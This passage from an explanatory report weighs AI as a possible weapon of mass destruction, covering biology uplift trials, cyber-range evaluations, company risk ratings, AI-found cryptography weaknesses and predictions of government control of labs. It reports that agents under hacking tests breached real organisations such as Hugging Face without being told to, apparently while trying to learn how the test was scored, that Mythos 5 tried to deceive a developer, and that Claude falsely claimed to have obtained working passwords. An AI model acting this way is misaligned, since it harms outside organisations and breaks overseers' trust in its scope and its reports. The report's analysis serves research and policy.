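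The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, so someone who passed all five tasks would still be a long way from carrying out an attack. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Participants also did not have to hide their work or turn a virus into a weapon.

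### Knowledge tests and written plans

Models do far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems.

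Beginners who use AI models can gain some of the models' ability on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from Scale AI's research division, found that beginners with models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and that they beat experts on several tests. On the virology test they scored 28%, which was above the experts' average but only about half of what the models scored alone. The beginners therefore failed to use much of the models' knowledge.

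The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a study of a task closer to laboratory work. People without expertise wrote instructions for recovering a virus, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set as those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20 of 100 people succeeded with only the internet, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would give about 54 successes in 100, or 2.7 times as many. That is still a large effect, and even the low end of the interval is well above 1, the value that would mean AI made no difference.

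AISI checked a selection of written protocols in a real laboratory and found that they could work. Transformer also reports that in AISI's internal studies, beginners with access to AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Measuring how much the AI contributed requires a comparison group, because some people can succeed without it. In Hong's trial, five people completed the core sequence without AI.

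A later study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, asked people with little relevant training to plan attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. One group used an unreleased model, another used a search engine, and a third started with a search engine and then revised its plans with the model. This let the researchers distinguish help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

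Some of the model-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. The chemical result matters because there is much less research on chemical weapons than on biological ones. AISI reports that models have also outperformed PhD-level experts on its chemistry questions, but nobody has published a chemical equivalent of the Active Site trial.

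SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises alarming accounts that experts who test chatbots for AI companies gave to the New York Times. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. The accounts show that safeguards sometimes fail, but they can't measure uplift, because there was no comparison group and the testers were experts. A beginner, unlike Relman, might not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake.

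### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Hong and colleagues think the users are part of the explanation. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, and a model only has to answer them. A beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and judge whether the advice is right. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

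The AI group also lost confidence in the models as the weeks passed, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. That makes sense for skills such as handling cells without contaminating them, which are easier to learn from video than from text.

Much of the failure, however, came from mistakes in planning rather than a lack of manual skill. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to work out which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested a mix of right and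 wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method on their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started from a correct plan. The models had often given bad advice on the part of the task they should have been best at. The 29 may also have been the most able participants, in which case 41% overstates how well the others would have done. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the others would have succeeded with better advice.

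If poor manual skill had caused most of the failures in the trial, better models would not have helped much. Wrong advice is easier to fix, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better.

Some biosecurity researchers argue that inexperience was never much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak object that people use "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, for everything from using a pipette to diagnosing a failure that no manual describes. They estimate that a beginner can learn to use a pipette in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose such failures takes years. They think the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills, which thousands of school and university students learn every year.

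The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected most beginners to fail at. But they had a well-stocked laboratory, and few completed the whole core sequence. Eight weeks is also short, since some of the skills on Jia's list take months to learn. A patient attacker, with or without AI, might therefore do better than Hong's participants, but the trial can't show how much better.

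Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They had overestimated the models the first time and may have overcorrected, since progress on knowledge tests has outpaced most forecasts. Repeating the trial would settle more than further argument, but the first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post recommends a new trial every six months.

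### Experts, and how companies rate their own models

The Active Site trial tested beginners. The same model might help a trained biologist more, because a biologist already has the manual skills and can spot a wrong answer. In Anthropic's 2026 tests for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who had a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. OpenAI had found much smaller effects with GPT-4 in 2024. Experts gained 0.88 points out of ten in accuracy and students gained 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. Both companies were testing their own products, and they assessed written answers rather than laboratory work. Laboratory trials with experts would be more informative, but according to METR's post they are harder to run because experts are hard to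 recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

Companies have had to decide on safeguards without such trials. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating a model as "High" risk in biology. Anthropic had already placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, partly because its own small trials showed that the model helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

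"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "has shown". Participants in the Active Site trial used Claude Opus 4, among other models, but had no clear advantage in the core sequence. Anthropic's decision may still have been sensible. METR argues in its post that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial proves the need for them, since both take many months. But because these ratings are precautionary, they don't show that AI has reached the level of a WMD.

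Anthropic now distinguishes between help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). Its June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanied Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but has not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The claim about uplift is stronger than the claims from 2025. The Active Site trial doesn't contradict it, because the trial involved neither well-resourced teams nor 2026 models, but no outside laboratory trial has confirmed it.

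### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Many sceptics hold that a lack of skill and organisation limits attackers more than a lack of information does. The two best-known modern cases support only part of that claim.

Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings and members with scientific training. It spent years trying to make biological weapons, but investigators know of nobody who died from them. It also made sarin, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than a competent military programme could have with the same kind of weapon. The cult had the same access to published science as anyone else, so a shortage of written information does not explain its failures well.

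AI might still have helped. A model that can work out why an experiment failed offers help that a textbook doesn't, and the cult's scientists may have lacked exactly that help. Advice would have helped less with the cult's other problems. The group was secretive, its members could not easily question their leaders, and it rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and sickened 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at a US Army laboratory, sent them alone. A panel of the US National Academies later found that the scientific evidence by itself could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, one man carried out a deadly biological attack when a wealthy organisation could not. He didn't need an organisation of his own because his job gave him training,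 equipment and material.

Skill appears to matter in both cases, while organisation matters mainly for people who lack a ready-made laboratory. The Active Site trial gave its participants the equipment and materials that Ivins had through his work and that Aum had to assemble for itself, and most of them still failed. Someone outside an institution would need AI to make up for missing training and would still have to obtain a laboratory and supplies. An insider like Ivins already has the training, laboratory and supplies, so AI might mainly help such a person attempt something more ambitious, an effect that trials with beginners can't detect.

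### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Gupta and colleagues confirmed one material improvement, for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and would probably kill far fewer people than an atomic bomb. The improvement was in the quality of written plans, and nobody in the study had to obtain radioactive material.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is still getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have produced and a terrorist group would have to steal or buy. The nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues gave their participants reflected this, since it covered acquiring and transporting material but not producing it. A government that already has uranium and engineers might gain more from AI, but a trial with beginners can't measure that.

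## Cyberattack tests and real incidents

The evidence on AI hacking is more direct than the evidence on biology, because a cyberattack needs no uranium, pathogen or laboratory, and researchers can let a model attempt a whole one against a copy of a company's network. Since April 2026, models have completed entire simulated attacks, and in July AI companies discovered that models under test had broken into real organisations. The break-ins caused little documented harm, and no known cyberattack, with or without AI, has killed nearly as many people as the worst nuclear and chemical attacks.

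### What a simulated network measures

The simplest hacking tests are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

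Researchers test that longer process on a cyber range, a simulated network with weaknesses that form a path to some target. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and must explore it, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally copy data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps as grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

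Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

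With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds 3 times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds 6 times could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. The two scores alone don't prove that the newer checkpoint was better. Results on a second test range, "Cooling Tower", also point to an improvement, since the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the April version never did. That test range includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery.

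The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, came close to completing all 32 steps of the first range. That leaves little room for the range to measure further improvement.

A range leaves out much of what protects a real network. AISI's ranges have no defensive software and no staff who look for intruders and shut them out, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The model doesn't have to break in from outside, and there is always a route to the target because the designers built one. However, AISI limited how much text each model could process per attempt, and it expects a higher limit would raise scores.

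AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. In assessing the risk of mass destruction, this uncertainty matters less for targets such as small water companies and rural clinics, which may not have a security team on duty at all hours as a national grid operator might.

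### Networks that fight back

A few experiments have tested AI attackers against active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on several simulated networks, first unopposed and then against AI agents that strengthened the machines' security and responded to the intrusion as it happened. On two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when unopposed and none against the best defence. In a military scenario, it went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none.

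The defence worked less well on a simulated business network, where the attacker moved at about a third of the speed but still took over more than half as many machines as before. When the team replaced the defending model with a smaller one, the defender detected the attacker ten times faster but then locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had with no defender.

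These results show that a high score on an undefended range can greatly overstate what a model would achieve against defenders. They may also overstate how well the defence would work. Some of the defending agents had full control of every machine from the start, and a hospital would hesitate to give an AI model that much control. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the smaller defending model. The stronger defender was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer attacking models have overtaken.

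Tests on real software avoid another weakness of the ranges, where someone has planted flaws for the model to find. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 such challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including one that let it run commands on servers with a widely used database program.

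| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place. The exploit for a common web browser, for example, worked with one of the browser's main defences switched off. Astra was much better than the older model at breaking in but apparently no better at staying hidden, the skill that matters most on a closely watched network. On a separate set of evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and the older model 51%.

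Defenders can use the same skill at finding flaws. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations then rose to 262% above the 2025 average in May. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from spending more money on the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

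The evidence of a jump was clearer for exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend across roughly fifteen tests. A jump in exploit ability favours attackers wherever repairs are slow, as they often are in power and water systems.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches "High" if it removes an obstacle that now limits attackers, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. To reach "Critical", it must do one of two things:

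- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical rating therefore means that OpenAI thinks a model could open a new route to harm on that scale, not that the model has caused any.

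OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the rating as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra as the first model at that level. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

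Irregular's tests help explain the rating but do not fully support it. Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used products, which comes close to meeting the first condition. But both conditions concern hardened targets, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened ones. OpenAI also ran its own tests and may have allowed for abilities that outside testers had not yet drawn out. If so, the rating is partly a precaution, like the earlier biology ratings, and is weaker evidence that Astra can cause a catastrophe.

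### Espionage and attacks nobody ordered

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

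The attackers got into only a few of their targets. They stole data, but Anthropic reported no physical damage. Claude's mistakes slowed them down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account. If the account is right, AI can do much of the work in an ordinary spying operation, but in this one people chose the targets, and they wanted information.

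Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No person chose the target. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

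At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

AISI had a similar incident in its own tests between 25 and 28 July. Investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In one case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software developer. AISI had deliberately switched off both models' filters for dangerous requests.

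| Incident | Who chose the target | Reported scale | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, reported November 2025 | Human operators | About 30 targets, with a few breached | Stolen data |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents | About 700 agents, one company | Intrusion into company systems |
| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic, July 2026 | AI models | Three organisations | Intrusions, and a malicious package on 15 systems |
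| AISI test incident, July 2026 | AI models | 19 actions in 10 test runs | Attempted deception of a developer |

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, but the summer ones are evidence that models sometimes attack outsiders without being told to. They happened at two competing companies and a government institute, so a fault in one product probably doesn't explain them. But the models were all taking hacking tests, and a model told to break into computers may be more likely to attack the wrong one than a model helping someone with a spreadsheet.

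### The discoveries in cryptography

On 3 December 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force met six technology companies. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, reported that the White House said afterwards that the participants had repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies had used that wording in a joint statement published the day before. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, published by The Paypers, reports that the statement did not name the affected cryptographic systems.

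In a joint statement, which Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) dates to 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries the government had meant were theirs. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and were keeping their methods secret.

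At first, many people connected the NSA's warning with four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new standards that governments want everyone to adopt, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on it. These "post-quantum" standards are designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could break many older methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as a response to the papers.

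A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in the lattice papers (the report also ran in the Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The two companies later said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the papers. According to Anthropic's description of the main result, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the method needs a quantum computer and beats existing methods only when the keys are much larger than any in use. More than 20 outside cryptographers reviewed the work and agreed that it falls far short of breaking the standards.

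The companies have still not said which cryptography is weak. The best public guess comes from the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, worked it out from the NSA's technical advice:

1. The NSA told organisations to look for several older methods. Its list took in the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which help secure a large share of internet connections, but left out RSA, another widely used method.
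2. It accepted larger elliptic curves and RSA as temporary replacements, which suggests that the problem lies with the 256-bit curves in particular.
3. It called the threat significant without mentioning any advance in building quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary ones.
4. It told everyone to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so it presumably has no new worry about those two.

The companies' statement later confirmed the fourth point. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, which is consistent with the first two points. Neither the government nor the AI companies have confirmed the rest.

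Valsorda points out that ruling out an "immediate and widespread" danger would still be accurate if an attack were possible now but so expensive that few organisations could afford it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA spoke of a "significant threat" on the same day and warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

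A working attack on elliptic curves could let someone read private messages, including old ones that had been recorded, because computers use the curves to agree on secret keys. It could also let an attacker forge the digital signatures that machines use to check that an update comes from its manufacturer. The attacker might then install harmful software on equipment whose owners had made no mistake. Stolen secrets can lead to deaths in a war, but a forged update comes closer to a weapon of mass destruction because it could reach the machines that run power stations and hospitals.

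The discoveries show that AI can weaken a defence shared by millions of systems, as well as find mistakes in individual programs. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses before any known attacker did, which gave defenders a head start. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will take longer, and someone else may find the same weaknesses before they finish.

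### Deaths and losses compared

In 2017 NotPetya, one of the worst cyberattacks so far, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and permanently scrambled their data. Western governments attribute the malicious software to Russian military intelligence. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, but nobody has confidently linked a death to it.

Cyberattacks on hospitals have probably killed people, though the deaths are hard to count. After criminals disabled a London blood-testing service in 2024, a hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, compared American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. It estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public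 insurance scheme mainly for older people, between 2016 and 2021. The true total was probably higher, because the study did not count patients with other insurance.

| Event | Deaths | Other damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | None known | About 230,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None known | About $10 billion |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016–2021 | 42 to 67 Medicare patients (estimate) | Delayed and diverted care |
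| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 17 others ill |
| Sarin in the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 14 | Thousands sought treatment |
| Chemical attack on Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | About 3,200 to 5,000 | Thousands injured |
| Atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | About 110,000 to 210,000 | Two cities destroyed |

Ransomware attacks on American hospitals may have killed more people than two of the smaller attacks with weapons of mass destruction, the anthrax letters and the Tokyo sarin attack, combined, although the ransomware deaths came from many separate attacks over six years. No cyberattack in history is comparable to the deadliest chemical and nuclear attacks. The chemical attack on Halabja killed dozens of times as many people as the estimated number killed by hospital ransomware, and the atomic bombs killed thousands of times as many.

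The UN definition is based on a weapon's "destructive effect", and no cyberattack so far has met it. Financial losses are a poor substitute for deaths in measuring that effect. NotPetya cost as much as a serious hurricane, but companies could replace the computers it disabled.

### How an attack could come close

Software can break machinery. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010, is thought to have ruined about 1,000 centrifuges. In a 2007 experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, American researchers wrecked a large diesel generator with computer commands alone. In 2017, attackers got into a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety system, which was designed to prevent explosions and gas releases. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt. An accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, so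 a successful attack on a plant's safety system could have the effect of a chemical weapon.

Past blackouts caused by accidents and storms give some idea of how many people a cyberattack on the power grid could kill. In *Lights Out* (2012), G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the August 2003 blackout, which lasted a day or two, caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, or roughly 11 per million residents. Hurricane Maria left much of Puerto Rico without power for months in 2017. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths over about six months, or some 900 per million.

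If an attack cut off power to 100 million people, it would cause about 1,100 deaths at New York's rate and about 90,000 at Puerto Rico's, which is close to the lower estimate for the two atomic bombs. The Puerto Rico figure is very rough. It could be too high because the hurricane also wrecked homes, roads and hospitals, which a cyberattack would not do. But Puerto Rico received help from the mainland, and a country with 100 million people without power would have much less help to spare.

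The length of a blackout matters more than the number of people who lose power. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. To keep a large region dark for months, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, such as the largest transformers, which can take a year or more to build and deliver. The attacker would also have to do this at many companies at about the same time, before the others disconnected their systems.

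Attacks on water supplies and hospitals have similar limits. In an accidental outbreak in 1993, a parasite got through Milwaukee's water treatment works, made about 400,000 people ill and killed more than 50, most of whom had weakened immune systems. A treatment failure can therefore hurt a whole city, but water companies test their supply, and most serve a single area. When one hospital loses its computers, ambulances go to the next one. An attack on every hospital in a region would remove that option and could kill many more people than the same number of separate attacks.

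AI could change this because so much of the difficulty is skilled labour. Power and water companies use different equipment, so an attacker has to study each system before doing lasting damage, which has limited even governments to a few targets at a time. If AI agents could do that work, an attacker could prepare hundreds of operations at once. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work on the same target. The Cooling Tower results suggest that models are starting to handle industrial systems too, although only in a simulation without defenders.

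The argument against this is that each added target is another chance to get caught. Agents that attack 300 companies may alert the whole industry with their first mistake, and judging by the evasion scores, models still make many. Operators in many places can switch to manual control, and they will have AI too. Criminals have little reason to cause mass destruction, because they want victims who can pay. A state that blacked out a rival's cities would risk a military response, so it would most likely do so only in a war that was already killing people in other ways.

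A cyberattack could cause mass destruction, but only by disabling services for a long time or releasing something toxic. It would kill less reliably than a nuclear weapon because the victims would have days or weeks to reduce the toll.

### What the lack of mass casualties shows

Essential services have depended on networked computers for about 30 years, and no cyberattack is known to have killed thousands of people. If such attacks happened at a steady average rate of more than once a decade, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be below 5%. This is good evidence that they are rarer than about once a decade, as long as the attackers are people with the tools of the past.

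The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence about the newest models. Mythos Preview finished AISI's range in April 2026, about eight months before the White House statement. By the same calculation, eight months without a disaster rule out only a rate above four or five a year, which nobody had predicted. In June the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI would transform attack and defence within months. The lack of a catastrophe by December is little evidence against that warning.

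Few attackers could use the best models during those months, either. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities. The Decoder reports that on the 32-step range, open models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap held, open models would have reached the April level around November 2026, though AISI cautions that they may not reproduce the latest jump on the same schedule. Open models are also cheap to run. A full attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

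The limited harm in the 2025 and 2026 incidents is weak evidence of what the same models could do for someone who wanted to cause a blackout. The spies were after information and the OpenAI agents were trying to find out how a test worked, so a blackout would not have helped either of them.

The months without a catastrophe are evidence against the strong claim that one would follow almost as soon as models could hack at this level. Epoch AI notes that sceptics made this point about GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview on many tests and went on general release without a disaster. Attackers still need a motive, a target and time to prepare, and defenders used some of that time to repair their software.

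## The argument that governments will take control

The best-known prediction that governments will take control of AI labs came in March 2026 from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, he argues that no state will let a private company keep the final say over anything as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Days earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

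### Thompson's argument

Thompson begins with international law, which he calls "fake" because no authority stands above states to enforce it. The United States can bomb Iran, he observes, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He then applies the same reasoning to a company and its own government. Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Laws and rights hold only as long as someone with enough force upholds them.
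2. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do.
3. The US government will not tolerate a private organisation that builds such a capability and insists on its own terms for its use.
4. AI is on course to become such a capability.
5. An AI lab must therefore leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive.

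For the fourth premise, Thompson relies mainly on Amodei, who in January 2026 compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson says that current models obviously don't rival the US military, but argues that if Amodei is right about where AI is heading, Amodei should expect the government to treat Anthropic as a rival power. Thompson made a similar conditional argument in April, when Anthropic presented its Mythos model as too dangerous to release. He saw reasons for scepticism, but wrote on Stratechery that the concerns would be deeper if the company was right.

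The conclusion amounts to soft nationalization at most, well short of nationalization in the strict sense. A lab that gives in keeps its shareholders and its other customers, but the state gains final authority over how people may use the models.

The argument also works for only one of the dangers people have in mind when they call AI a weapon of mass destruction, because Thompson's third premise requires AI that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, or something close to it. North Korea's bomb restrains the United States because North Korea could use it to retaliate. A model that helps a beginner grow a virus gives its maker no such power over the US government, however many people the virus might kill. The government would have good reason to test, restrict or withdraw that model, but no reason to fear the company as a rival for power.

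A lab in San Francisco is much weaker than a nuclear-armed state. Its staff are subject to American courts and police, and its models run in data centres that officials could order shut. This makes a takeover easier, but it also lets the government wait, because taking over later would not be much harder. The government would lose that option only if AI gave the lab some means of resisting.

### Prediction and endorsement

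Many readers took the article as a defence of the Pentagon's actions. Gruber (2026), on the blog Daring Fireball, reports that Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, called it "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. Thompson told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that it was "not a normative article" and that he should have said so in the text. When he wrote that an independent power base would not be "tolerable", he meant that the people who hold power would not tolerate it. He himself wanted Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass a law against the kind of surveillance that worried the company.

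Thompson also states his preferences in the article. He writes that he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, that he distrusts Amodei's judgement, and that he would rather the US government held such power than Amodei did. He thinks elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Readers can accept or reject his prediction whether or not they share these views.

### Three replies

Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei, accepts the core of Thompson's case in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He bases his argument on the state's monopoly on force. If a private group could defeat the state, the state could no longer make laws or protect anyone, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Smith concludes that any state will try to seize control of frontier AI "in some way" once AI seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.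 "In some way" could mean anything from a licence to a takeover, so the prediction would be hard to prove wrong.

Smith then notes that anybody can rent an AI agent without a licence, which is a difficulty for his own view. One explanation is that AI, like the car, is too useful to restrict as a weapon. He suspects the main reason is that nobody has yet used an agent to kill large numbers of people, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before 11 September 2001. He thinks such an attack with an agent is extremely likely. If he is right that governments learn mainly from disasters, their inaction today is weak evidence about what they would do after one, and argument alone may never move them.

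Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is more critical. Wiblin (2026) objects that Thompson slides from describing how powerful people behave to telling others to accept it. He also asks what a government would do if it had really concluded that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons. He would expect it to:

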